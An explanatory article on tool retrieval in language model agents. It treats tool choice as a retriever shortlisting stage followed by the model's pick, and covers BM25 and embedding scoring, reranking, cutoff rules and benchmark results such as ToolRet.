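# Tool retrieval as two-stage choice in language model agents

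## What is tool retrieval, and in what sense is it a two-stage choice?

Tool retrieval is the process of selecting a few software tools from a large collection for a language model to see while it works on a particular request. It is used in agents, which are systems where a language model carries out a task over several steps by calling outside software to look things up, send messages or change records. An agent may have hundreds or thousands of tools. The choice among them usually has two stages. A separate program, the retriever, first picks a few tools, and the model then chooses from those. If the retriever leaves out the best tool for the request, the model cannot choose it.

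### What a tool is to a model

A language model reads and writes text, so its tools must be described to it in text. Anthropic's *Define tools*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, gives the usual form: a name, a plain-language description, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. One example is get_weather, described as "Get the current weather in a given location". Its schema requires a location and optionally accepts a unit, celsius or fahrenheit. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which applications discover and call outside tools, uses the same fields plus an optional display title. Anthropic's interface puts the definitions in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the user's message. When a developer has just written a tool, this text is normally the only information the model has about it,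 and Anthropic advises describing each tool in at least three or four sentences.

The model requests a call to such a tool, and the application runs it. In an example from Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model replies with a structured call that contains the name get_weather and the location "San Francisco, CA". The application looks up the weather and sends back "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy", which the model uses to answer the user. OpenAI documents the same exchange for its models.

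### Why applications do not show every tool

An application with ten tools can put every definition in the prompt. With a larger catalogue (the set of all tools an agent could use), length becomes a problem. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and tool definitions count against the limit on how much a model can read at once. OpenAI also bills them as input. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five MCP servers, each a program that offers a bundle of tools. Together they supply 58 tools, whose definitions use about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts, including about 26,000 for GitHub's 35 tools and 21,000 for Slack's 11. Anthropic has seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

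The number of tokens per tool varies a good deal. In Anthropic's 58-tool setup, the average is about 950 tokens, and a Slack tool takes about 1,900. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, use a figure of roughly 200 tokens per description, while Anthropic elsewhere puts 50 tools at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, counted 59,278 tokens for a catalogue of 257 tools, hardly more than Anthropic's 58 tools need. The number of tools is thus a poor guide to the total token count, which depends heavily on how long the definitions are.

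Zhang's catalogue would fit in the prompt of the model used in the study, but showing all of it would use tokens at every call to the model. Much larger catalogues would be harder to fit. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* sets a limit of 10,000 searchable tools per request, which would take up two million tokens at 200 tokens each. Many tools are available to connect, and according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), one research effort collected 64,611 MCP servers and got 37,288 of them ready for testing.

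A long list of tools may also make the right one harder to pick. Anthropic says this problem starts at 30 to 50 tools. OpenAI makes a "soft suggestion" of fewer than 20 at the start of a turn, and GitHub warns users of its Copilot command-line agent about the same problem without giving such a precise figure. These are vendors' rules of thumb, and they do not agree closely.

### One request, from catalogue to call

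Suppose a developer asks an agent with the 58 tools above to open a pull request on GitHub, which is a proposal to change shared code. At first, none of the 58 tool definitions are in the prompt. The retriever scores each tool by comparing its definition with the request, for instance by shared words or closeness of meaning. The k tools with the highest scores, where k might be five, form the shortlist, and their full definitions go into the prompt. The model reads these definitions alongside the request, chooses the tool that creates pull requests, and writes a call with the title and branch filled in. The application runs the call and returns the result.

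The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an external retriever that scores tool descriptions and passes the top k to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same division of labour in production systems, where a retrieval layer filters the tools before the model makes the final selection. An agent with a long task may repeat both stages many times. In *TRACER* (2026), for example, the retriever selects a new small set of candidates at every step, taking into account the calls already made, and the model still makes the final choice.

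In some products, such as Anthropic's tool search, the model writes the search query. Anthropic's search returns up to five tools by default, and the model chooses among them. The model therefore influences the first stage, but it can still call only tools that the search returns or the developer provides.

### Where the pipeline can fail

Repantis and colleagues insist on separating whether the right tool was on the shortlist, whether the model chose it, and whether the call succeeded. The right tool, called the gold tool, is the one a benchmark marks as correct for a given request.

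The right tool may not be shown to the model, may be shown but not chosen, or may be chosen but called wrongly. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) includes examples of the first two failures. In one, a keyword-matching retriever missed the gold tool, whose name shared no keyword with the request. In the other, a user wanted a list of running "code-sandbox-mcp" containers. The gold tool, which the user had named, came third in the retrieved list, but the system chose a generic container-management tool instead. In an example of the third failure from Anthropic, a user asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place. The model correctly picks get_weather but may then guess New York as the location.

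For a request that needs one tool, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(shown) × P(chosen, given shown) × P(called correctly, given chosen)

If each of the three factors is 0.9, their product is about 0.73. The middle factor, choice accuracy, is how often the model picks the gold tool when that tool is on the shortlist. A longer shortlist can only raise the chance that the gold tool is on it, but may lower choice accuracy.

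The share of failures at each stage depends on the setup. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) had agents answer 830 questions by searching a library of 4,450 functions. In 53 to 66 per cent of the failed attempts, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in any search result. In another 12 to 26 per cent it appeared but the agent never used it. In 6 to 14 per cent the agent used the right function incorrectly, and in the rest it failed to combine several functions. The researchers disabled the first function an agent tried so that it had to find another route, which made the search stage unusually hard. The models were also from GPT-4o's generation, so the shares are unlikely to be the same for current agents.

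Anthropic, by contrast, names wrong tool selection and incorrect parameters as the most common failures. The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic is describing setups that load every definition in advance, where a missing tool cannot be the problem. Wang and colleagues also ran a version of their test with all the needed functions in the prompt, mixed with irrelevant ones. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share of failures in which the model overlooked a function in the prompt rose from 33 per cent with 3 functions to 55 per cent with 81.

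When an agent calls something other than the gold tool, its calls alone don't show whether the gold tool never reached the shortlist or the model ignored it. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the shortlist.

### Recall and completeness

Two measures describe the first stage. Recall at k is the fraction of the tools a request needs that appear among the first k tools the retriever returns, averaged over requests. Completeness at k is the share of requests for which those k tools include every tool needed. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025), which introduced a large benchmark for tool retrieval, takes the completeness measure from COLT, a 2024 retrieval method.

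Recall and completeness are the same when a request needs only one tool, but they can differ when it needs more. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must find an issue in Linear, a project tracker, and then edit it. If the shortlist includes the editing tool but not the finding tool, recall is 50 per cent, but completeness is zero and the agent cannot do the job.

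Zhang tested how much the retriever's shortlist affects success on 60 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated environment of everyday apps. The retriever passed on 16 tools per task. The agent solved all 21 tasks whose shortlist included every needed tool, but only 2 of the 39 whose shortlist lacked at least one. Tasks with complete shortlists may also have been easier, so Zhang reran the other 39 with exactly the tools they needed, and the agent solved 26. Missing tools therefore explain most of the gap, but the remaining 13 tasks failed for some other reason.

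### The vocabulary of choice

So far, "right" and "wrong" have meant whether a choice matches a benchmark's label. Economists and decision theorists also ask whether a chooser's choices are consistent with each other, which can be judged without labels.

A menu is the set of options from which a choice is made. If tools A, B and C could all serve the same request, {A, B, C} and {B, C} are two possible menus. A choice function is a rule that assigns to each menu one of its options. The request stays fixed throughout, because an agent can call a weather tool for one question and a calendar for the next without being inconsistent.

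The best-known test of consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. In its general form, it requires that a chooser who picks x from a menu containing y never picks y from a menu containing x. An agent violates the axiom if it calls B when A, B and C are available but calls C when only B and C are. The first choice implies that B ranks above C and the second implies the reverse, so no ranking of the three tools yields both.

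This is a menu effect, a change in the choice between two tools caused by which other tools are available. A developer who installs A would see calls move from C to B, but A would not appear in the record of calls because the agent never calls it.

According to Brandt and Harrenstein's *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009), Amartya Sen showed that a preference relation can account for a pattern of choices exactly when the pattern meets two conditions. The contraction condition requires an option chosen from a large menu to remain chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. The expansion condition requires an option chosen from each of two menus to be chosen from the two combined. The agent above violates contraction because it chooses B from three tools but no longer chooses B once A is removed. For a chooser that picks exactly one option from every possible menu,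 contraction implies expansion and is equivalent to WARP.

Language models complicate matters, since the same model may answer the same request differently on different runs. A single switch from C to B could be chance. For choosers of this kind theorists compare probabilities, and the usual benchmark is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the odds of choosing x rather than y do not depend on what else is on offer. Say a model picks C 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent from {B, C}, which makes the odds three to two. Tool A joins the menu and draws 20 per cent of the choices. Under IIA, C falls to 48 per cent and B to 32, and the odds stay at three to two. If A takes its whole share from C instead, B and C stand at 40 per cent each and IIA fails. (Some theorists use the same name for the contraction condition on single choices, which is a different requirement.)

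### Whose preferences?

The idea that people choose in two stages predates language models by half a century. In *Consider or Choose?*, Akchen and Mitrofanov (2023) trace it to marketing research. Howard and Sheth (1969) described the "evoked set" of products that a buyer has in mind, and Wright and Barbour (1977) described the "consideration set", the options a person weighs out of all those available. Akchen and Mitrofanov give the example of a traveller who finds five hundred hotels on a booking site, filters them by rating, price and stars until three are left, and then compares those. Hauser found in 1978 that consideration sets explained nearly three quarters of the variation in choice data, while a model based on preferences alone explained a quarter.

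A shortlist of tools is a consideration set in this sense, but the traveller both sets the filters and picks the hotel, whereas in an agent the retriever filters and the model picks. The retriever and the model may rank the same tools differently. The system's menu is the whole catalogue, while the model's menu is only the shortlist. If r(S) is the shortlist that the retriever draws from a catalogue S, and m is the model's choice function, the system's choice is m(r(S)).

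The analysis of preference varies from one discipline to another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out. For the axioms above, it is enough that some ranking reproduces the choices, but even a preference in this thin sense has to belong to something. An observer who knows that B and C were both in the catalogue, and sees the agent call B, will infer that B ranks higher. If both tools were on the shortlist, that ranking is the model's. If the retriever had dropped C, the model never compared the two, and the ranking comes from the retriever's scores. The observer therefore can't tell from the catalogue and the call alone whether the choice shows the model's preference or the retriever's.

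## How does a retriever turn a catalogue into a shortlist?

A retriever scores every tool in the catalogue against the request, then applies a cut-off rule to turn the scores into a shortlist. Researchers have mostly worked on the scores, but the rule matters too, because different rules can produce quite different shortlists from the same scores.

This example shows the arithmetic with an invented catalogue of five tools and an invented request, "Book a table for four near the office".

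- reserve_restaurant: "Reserve seats at a restaurant."
- create_table: "Insert a table into an office document."
- find_book: "Search for a book by title or author."
- find_places: "List cafes and restaurants near an address."
- order_supplies: "Order paper and pens for an office."

The right tool is reserve_restaurant. Its name and description have no word in common with the request except "a".

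### Scoring by shared words

BM25, short for "Best Match 25", is a formula from the 1990s that scores a text by the words it shares with a query. It needs no training, and *Latent Terms* (2026) describes it as still surprisingly competitive with neural methods, especially after tuning. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives the formula in full:

BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl)]

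IDF(t) = ln[(N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) + 1]

Q is the request and D is the text of one tool. The sum runs over the words t of the request, and f(t, D) counts how often t occurs in D. The constants k₁ and b are typically 1.5 and 0.75. (k₁ has nothing to do with k, the length of the shortlist.)

The first factor, inverse document frequency (IDF), gives rare words more weight. N is the number of tools, and n(t) is the number whose text contains the word t. "Table" occurs in one of the five tools and gets a weight of ln 4, or 1.39. "Office" occurs in two and gets 0.88. "Four" occurs in none, so it adds nothing to any score.

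The fraction makes each repeat of a word add less than the one before, an effect known as saturation. In a text of average length, one mention multiplies the word's weight by 1, two mentions by 1.43 and ten by 2.17. The multiplier never exceeds k₁ + 1, which is 2.5 here.

The last part corrects for length, since a long description will contain more of the request's words by chance. |D| is the number of words in the tool's text, and avgdl is the average over the catalogue. The parameter b sets the strength of this correction, from none at 0 to full at 1 (*Integrating the Probabilistic Models BM25/BM25F into Lucene*, 2009).

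The retriever scores the five tools on their names and descriptions, after splitting each name at the underscore and removing common words such as "a" and "for", which leaves an average of six words per tool. The right tool scores zero, while create_table scores 2.86, because "table" occurs twice and contributes 1.39 × 1.43 = 1.98, and "office" adds 0.88. The tool find_book scores 1.98 because "book" occurs in it twice. At seven words, find_places is slightly longer than average, so its one mention of "near" adds 1.29 instead of 1.39.

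If the shortlist has two places, create_table and find_book fill them, because BM25 can't distinguish booking a table from a book or a table in a document. But BM25 does well when a request contains the exact name of a tool or product. Embeddings alone struggle with such requests, according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026).

### Scoring by meaning

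An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text. A neural network called an encoder produces it, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The retriever can encode all the tools in advance. When a request arrives, it encodes the request and compares the two vectors by cosine similarity, which Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ToolRerank*, write as:

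sim(q, d) = (v_q · v_d) / (‖v_q‖ × ‖v_d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Suppose that vectors have three dimensions, which stand for eating out, documents and location. Real encoders use hundreds of dimensions, which have no readable labels. If the request has the vector (2, 0, 1) and reserve_restaurant has the vector (3, 0, 1), the numerator is 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 7, the lengths are √5 and √10, and the similarity is 0.99. The other vectors in the table are also invented.

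| Tool | BM25 score | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| reserve_restaurant | 0.00 | (3, 0, 1) | 0.99 |
| create_table | 2.86 | (0, 3, 1) | 0.14 |
| find_book | 1.98 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.00 |
| find_places | 1.29 | (1, 0, 2) | 0.80 |
| order_supplies | 0.88 | (0, 1, 1) | 0.32 |

The embedding shortlist of two is reserve_restaurant and find_places. Neither tool is on the BM25 shortlist, so the same model would choose from entirely different tools depending on the retriever.

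An encoder learns which requests go with which tools from pairs of the two. For each request, training uses the right tool (the positive) and some wrong ones (the negatives). A common loss function is:

loss = −ln[exp(s⁺/c) / (exp(s⁺/c) + Σ exp(s⁻/c))]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the request and the right tool, each s⁻ is the similarity between the request and a wrong tool, and c is a constant. The loss falls as the right tool's vector moves towards the request's vector and the wrong tools' vectors move away from it.

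The choice of negatives affects how well training works. *When Tool-Backed Skill Retrieval Fails* (2026) reports that training BGE-M3, a general-purpose encoder, worked best with wrong tools that the encoder was likely to confuse with the right one, such as find_places in the example. These gave 88.5 per cent coverage, against 87.8 for wrong tools with high BM25 scores, such as create_table. Random wrong tools helped less, and those from the same category as the right one did markedly worse. Perhaps some tools in the same category could have served the request, in which case training would have penalised good matches.

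### ToolLLM's retriever and its successors

Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built the first large system of this kind, *ToolLLM*. They collected 16,464 application programming interfaces (APIs), each counted here as a tool, from the marketplace RapidAPI. They had ChatGPT write nearly 200,000 instructions that the APIs could serve, then used the pairs of instructions and APIs to train an encoder based on BERT, a language model from 2018. Their retriever passed the five highest-scoring APIs to the agent's model.

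They measured the retriever by NDCG, which is higher when relevant tools rank nearer the top. On the first five results, it averaged 84.9 out of 100, against 45.4 for an OpenAI embedding model without this training and 17.0 for BM25. BM25's score depends on the set-up, since Zheng and colleagues measured 44.4 on test requests from the same benchmark. The model completed slightly more tasks with the five retrieved APIs (67.3 per cent) than with the benchmark's own gold APIs (66.7 per cent). Qin and colleagues say this is because the retriever often found similar APIs that worked better.

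The training did not carry over well to other catalogues. *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (Tang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested the 2023 retriever on five datasets. The retriever beat BM25 on ToolBench, the source of its training data, by 0.49 to 0.37 (NDCG for the first ten results, on a scale of 0 to 1). The two were level on APIBank, and BM25 was ahead on the other three.

Larger encoders have since taken its place. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) tests general-purpose models such as Qwen3-Embedding alongside Tool-Embed, which is trained on tool data and comes in versions with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. *PORTS* (2026) changes the training target, so that the retriever learns to favour the descriptions that most help the language model produce the correct call. An encoder trained only on request-tool pairs gets no information about that model, so this change should bring the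 retriever's ranking closer to what the model can use.

### Merging two rankings

Since BM25 and embeddings fail on different requests, some retrievers use both. BM25 scores have no fixed upper limit and cosines never exceed 1, so adding them makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion instead combines the two lists using only the ranks. A tool in position r of a list gets 1 / (60 + r) points, where 60 is the usual constant, and the retriever adds each tool's points from both lists.

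Saha and colleagues describe SCOUT, PayPal's retriever, which works this way over more than 2,000 tools. It cut tool definitions from 140,200 tokens to about 1,300. Before ranking, it excludes tools on servers that the user has no permission to use. If the embedding service fails, SCOUT falls back on BM25 alone, so the same request over the same catalogue could produce a different shortlist.

Fusion does not always put the right tool on the shortlist. In the example, create_table ranks first and fourth in the two lists and find_places ranks third and second. Both narrowly outscore the right tool, reserve_restaurant, which ranks last and first, so they fill the two-tool shortlist.

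### Reranking

An encoder turns the request and each tool into vectors separately, so it cannot compare them word by word. *MagicSelector* (2026) points out that this limitation matters most when several tools have similar descriptions but differ in their constraints, inputs or effects. A cross-encoder can pick up such differences because it reads the request and one tool's description together, then returns a single relevance score. But it can run only after the request arrives, and it has to run once for every tool, so a catalogue of 16,000 tools would require 16,000 runs per request.

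The usual compromise is to let a fast retriever pick perhaps 10 to 50 candidates and have the cross-encoder reorder only those. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* also tests general-purpose language models for reordering. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of reordering on ToolBench, separately for tools seen and unseen in training. The figures are recall at 5, in per cent.

| Candidates reranked | Tools seen in training | Unseen tools |
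|---|---|---|
| none | 86.3 | 64.0 |
| 10 | 88.9 | 69.6 |
| 30 | 85.8 | 74.7 |
| 50 | 84.4 | 74.4 |

Reranking 10 candidates improved results for both seen and unseen tools. With 30 or 50, results for seen tools fell below those of the encoder alone, while results for unseen tools improved much further. The encoder already ranked seen tools well, so extra candidates mostly made the cross-encoder more likely to promote a wrong one. When the right tool was unseen, it was more often far down the encoder's list. Zheng and colleagues therefore kept seen tools only if they were in the top 10 and unseen tools only if they were in the top 50. Together with a second adjustment for related tools, this raised average recall from 75.2 to 84.2 per cent.

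A reranker splits the first stage of the choice into two steps. It reorders the tools that the fast retriever returns, so it can move a tool from 40th place to first but cannot recover one that the retriever left out.

### Tools as tokens

Generative retrieval does not need a separate index. Developers add a new token to the language model's vocabulary for each tool and train the model to produce the right one. *Re-Initialization Token Learning for Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early example, ToolkenGPT, in which the model predicts each next token from a combined set of words and tools. If that token is a tool, the model stops generating text, fills in the tool's inputs and resumes once the result is back. *ToolSense* (2026) reproduces a training prompt in which the model must answer a user's request with the tool token alone.

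When a model calls a tool by producing that tool's token, a single model chooses from the whole catalogue, without a shortlist. This approach can be accurate. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports ToolBench results for ToolGen, a system with one token per tool. On single-tool requests, ToolGen's NDCG for the first five results was 91.5, compared with 75.0 for a trained embedding retriever. On the hardest multi-tool requests, the scores were 84.8 and 42.9, respectively.

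The drawback is the number of new tokens. ToolBench would add nearly 47,000 to the 128,256 that Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, already has. The new tokens would start without meaning, and Fang and colleagues warn that adding so many could damage the model's general command of language. Their system, ToolWeaver, instead names each tool with a short sequence of codes. With L sets of K codes, it can name up to K^L tools using only L × K new tokens, so two sets of 256 codes could name 65,536 tools with 512 new tokens. Tools that people often use together, such as a weather tool and an air-quality tool, tend to share a first code. As the model writes a sequence, the system blocks any code that would not lead to an existing tool. ToolWeaver scored higher than both ToolGen and the embedding retriever.

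Adding a new tool still requires more training when tools are represented as tokens, whereas an embedding retriever only has to encode the new tool's description. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend tool tokens for fairly stable catalogues and external retrievers for those that change often.

### Which text the retriever reads

All of these methods depend on the text available about a tool. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) surveys the tool documentation in 14 datasets. All 14 include tool names and descriptions, and 13 include the names of inputs, but only 4 include usage examples, and only 4 name the values a tool returns.

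Adding text to a tool's description can change the ranking. Suppose the developer of reserve_restaurant adds the example request "Book me a table for two tonight" to its description. BM25 now matches "book" and "table", so the tool's score rises from 0 to 1.53, putting it second behind create_table. The score of find_book falls from 1.98 to 1.30, although its text is the same, because "book" is no longer unique to it.

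Chakraborty (2026), in *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval of Unused Tools*, measured a similar effect with embeddings. Chakraborty added past requests to the index as extra entries for the tools that had handled them, and scored each tool by its best-matching entry. On a catalogue of 3,180 tools, the share of requests with a right tool in the top five rose from 65.8 to 80.1 per cent for tools that could have such examples. For a set of tools that no agent had used yet, it fell from 73.3 to 40.0 per cent. The loss for unused tools was about the same on a second catalogue and less than two points on a third.

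Extra entries give a tool more chances to match a request, so tools without them can only fall in the ranking. Unused tools did about as badly when Chakraborty replaced the examples with equally long usage text, mostly from other tools, so the content of the examples hardly mattered for this drop. Scoring documentation and usage separately, and using only the documentation score for tools without usage text, avoided the problem. On the first catalogue, unused tools then did 5 points better than with documentation alone, and the other tools did 15 points better. Another option is to give every tool examples. *Efficient and Scalable Estimation of Tool Representations in Vector Space* (2024) introduces Tool2Vec, which builds each tool's vector from example requests instead of its description.

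Tang and colleagues take the separation further. A language model first rewrites each tool's documentation into four fields: description, parameters, response and examples. For each request, it also writes a matching set of fields, such as the kind of tool the user needs and the inputs that the request supplies. The retriever compares field with field and adds up the results:

S(q, t) = Σ w_f × S_f(q, t) + b − P(q, t)

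S_f is the match on field f, w_f is a weight learned from examples, and b is a constant. P is a penalty that grows when the request doesn't supply the inputs a tool needs. For example, a flight-booking tool that requires a passport number would score lower if the user hadn't given one.

With a small encoder on ToolBench, this raised NDCG for the first ten results from 0.28 to 0.54. Most of the gain came from having matching fields on both sides, since a plain average of the four field scores already reached 0.51. Rewriting the documentation alone gave 0.29, and on another dataset it made results worse. The penalty made almost no difference on two of three datasets and added 0.017 on the third. Of the single fields, the description worked best and the examples came second, while the parameters did poorly. An agent with ten retrieved tools also solved 5.5 to 11.9 percentage points more tasks,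 depending on the underlying retriever. The method needs an extra call to a language model for every request.

How a developer divides up the catalogue can matter more than the choice of encoder. In *Tool-to-Agent Retrieval*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2025) put the names and descriptions of 527 tools and the 70 MCP servers that offer them into one index, then searched it for the right server. Recall at 5 was between 0.80 and 0.87 with all eight encoders they tried, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for an earlier method using the same encoders.

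### From scores to a shortlist

A top-k filter keeps the k tools with the highest scores. In SCOUT, k is 5 by default, and callers can set it anywhere from 1 to 20. Fixing k makes the length of the prompt easy to predict, but the filter passes on k tools even if only one or none of them is relevant.

A threshold filter keeps every tool whose score passes a fixed threshold, so the number of tools kept varies with the request and can be zero. Yang and colleagues describe TinyAgent, a system for phones and laptops. It uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that each tool is relevant and keeps those above 50 per cent, which cuts the prompt by nearly half. In the invented catalogue, a threshold of 0.5 on cosine similarity keeps reserve_restaurant and find_places, while a threshold of 1 on the BM25 score keeps three tools, all wrong.

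A cutoff only makes sense for the scores it was set for. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses a BM25 cutoff of 3, which no cosine score can reach. None of the five invented tools reaches it either, because even the rarest word in such a small catalogue has a weight of only 1.39. The paper's training catalogue has 1,419 tools. By the formula above, a word that occurs in 70 of them still has a weight of 3, so one match on a moderately rare word is enough.

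Zhou and colleagues combine the two rules. Their model splits a request into steps, and BM25 scores every tool for each step. The retriever keeps only the tools that score above 3, and at most the top 15 of those. The model then picks one of them. If no tool scores above 3, the system moves on without choosing a tool for that step. Other systems learn how long the list should be for each request.

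The rules also respond differently when the catalogue grows. Suppose a developer adds a sixth tool, book_table, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the request. Under a top-2 filter, it replaces find_places, which the model can no longer choose. Under a threshold of 0.5, all three tools reach the model. The combined rule removes an existing tool only when the list is already full. These results assume cosine scores, which depend only on the request and the tool, whereas a BM25 score can change whenever the catalogue does.

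## How often does the right tool reach the shortlist?

The answer depends on the catalogue, how users phrase their requests and which tools count as right. On ToolRet, a large public benchmark from 2025, the best retriever ranked every needed tool in the top ten for about a third of requests. This rose to about half of requests when the retriever was also given a hint about the kind of tool to look for.

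### ToolRet

*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* introduced ToolRet, which has 7,615 retrieval tasks and 43,215 tools. Most earlier tests of tool use gave the model 10 to 20 tools that people had already picked for the task, so they barely tested retrieval. The researchers pooled more than 30 of these datasets, released between August 2023 and December 2024. They grouped similar requests, kept one from each group and merged duplicate tool collections. About 37,000 of the tools are web APIs, 3,800 are functions in program code and 2,400 are apps with free-form descriptions.

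Each task has a request, its gold tools and a short instruction describing the kind of tool to look for. GPT-4o wrote the instructions after seeing both the request and the gold tools' documentation. One request is for a grocery store near a given address with a good selection of limes for Easter. Its three gold tools are a grocery search, a list of food items and an API that returns a random pastry recipe containing a chosen ingredient. A retriever that leaves out the pastry API loses points, so some of the low scores may reflect odd labels.

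The main score is again NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, which *Tool Retrieval Bridge* (2026) traces to Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002). The formula is:

DCG@k = Σ g(i) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG@k = DCG@k / (highest possible DCG@k)

The sum runs over positions 1 to k, and g(i) is 1 if the tool in position i is a gold tool and 0 if not. A list with all the gold tools at the top gets the highest possible DCG. For a request with one gold tool, NDCG@10 is 1 if that tool comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.29 if it comes tenth and 0 if it comes any lower. Completeness at 10 fits this section's question better, because the model can call a tool from any position on a shortlist of ten.

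The researchers tested BM25, embedding models of many sizes, cross-encoders and general-purpose language models that reordered another retriever's results. These are some of the scores, out of 100, with averages that weight the three kinds of tool equally.

| Retriever | NDCG@10, request only | NDCG@10, with instruction | Completeness at 10, request only | Completeness at 10, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
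| BM25 | 22.3 | 36.5 | 22.2 | 39.0 |
| ColBERT | 19.5 | 23.8 | 18.7 | 26.7 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 29.0 | 46.0 | 26.0 | 45.4 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 33.8 | 42.7 | 32.1 | 43.4 |
| bge-reranker-v2-gemma | 35.5 | 47.5 | 34.1 | 48.9 |

The cross-encoder in the last row reordered NV-Embed-v1's results, but this helped little when it had only the request. Another reranker, MonoT5, lowered NDCG from 33.8 to 28.9.

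The researchers suggest that the instructions help because some models have learned to follow them, but that can't be the whole explanation, since BM25 only counts shared words and still gained 14 points. Its score on code functions nearly doubled, from 21.2 to 41.9. GPT-4o probably copied words from the gold tools' documentation into the instructions. One of the sample instructions in its prompt contains the phrase "returning the t-statistic, p-value", which is almost the wording of the gold tool's description. An agent that is still looking for a tool has not read that tool's documentation, so the scores without instructions are a better guide to how a retriever handles a bare request.

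### Why document retrievers do worse on tools

Models that are better at finding documents also tend to be better at finding tools. Their scores on ToolRet correlate at 0.79 with their scores on the retrieval part of MTEB, a standard benchmark for text embeddings, though the ToolRet scores are lower.

*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* gives two reasons. One is that requests share few words with tool documentation. The overlap is 0.06 on ToolRet and 0.27 on MTEB, as measured by ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words shared by two texts. The other is that most of these models were trained to match questions with passages that answer them, whereas a tool's documentation describes an operation and its inputs.

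The training explanation fits the results better. Low word overlap should hurt BM25 most, yet BM25 beat ColBERT, a neural retriever trained on web search questions. The researchers also assembled more than 200,000 examples from three tool datasets, and every retriever they trained on them improved.

Poor retrieval also lowered the agent's results. With tools retrieved by the embedding model bge-large, GPT-3.5 completed 50.6 per cent of one group of ToolBench tasks, 11.4 points less than with the benchmark's own tools. Qin and colleagues found no such loss on ToolBench, but they had trained their retriever on it.

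### Scores for newer retrievers

The ToolRet results are now mainly of historical interest, although newer embedding models have not scored much higher. *Diffusion-Pretrained Dense and Contextual Embeddings* (Eslami, Gaiduk and colleagues, 2026) compares Perplexity's models on ToolRet with the older models' scores with instructions. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 44.5 on NDCG@10 and the 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1, both below the 46.0 of gte-Qwen2-1.5B, a model from 2024. The larger Perplexity model scored higher than gte-Qwen2-1.5B on web APIs (42.1 to 37.5) but lower on code functions (41.6 to 47.4).

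In *Tools are under-documented*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used language models to add structured fields to tool descriptions. They combined this fuller documentation with ToolRet's requests to make a benchmark called Tool-DE, and trained Tool-Embed on data of this kind. Tool-Embed-4B averages 52.0 on Tool-DE, against 45.8 for the larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Scores on Tool-DE and ToolRet are not directly comparable, because the tool documentation differs.

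### When more than one tool is right

All the scores so far count only one tool, or one set of tools, as correct for each request. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, from September 2026, challenges this. One of its examples is a request for historical events on a given calendar date. The labelled tool is QueryHistoryToday, but the catalogue has four others that do the same job, and a retriever that returns any of those instead scores zero.

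The problem comes from how developers build these datasets. They typically sample some tools, ask a language model to write a request that those tools can serve, and label those tools as the correct ones. Nobody checks whether other tools would work as well, and pooling 30 datasets adds many more tools that might.

The ToolRet paper anticipates this objection, arguing that apparently similar tools often differ in their inputs or scope and that a good retriever should find the most suitable one. For example, a search tool with a language setting suits a request for news in Chinese better than one without. This defence is fair where such a difference exists. But if the request was written for one tool and nobody compared that tool with the alternatives, the label is weak evidence that it is the most suitable.

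To find the missing labels, *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* uses a three-stage procedure called ToolEX:

1. DeepSeek-V3.2 splits each request into steps, one for each gold tool, and describes each step without naming the tool.
2. Qwen3-Embedding-4B retrieves 20 candidates for each step. GPT-4o-mini compares each candidate's documentation with the gold tool's and accepts it if it performs the same core operation and returns what the step needs. If in doubt, it must answer no.
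3. The procedure combines the accepted tools into sets that cover the whole request, and Claude Sonnet 5 checks whether each set is sufficient.

ToolEX found at least one equivalent tool for 67.9 per cent of the steps in Tool-DE's 7,360 requests. On average, each step had 4.2 suitable tools, including the gold tool, and each request had 5.3 valid tool sets. Most steps can therefore be completed with more than one tool in this catalogue, and the retriever often determines which of these the model sees.

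The relabelled benchmark, ToolEQ, scores a retriever's list against every valid set and keeps the best result:

score(q) = max over C of score(L, C)

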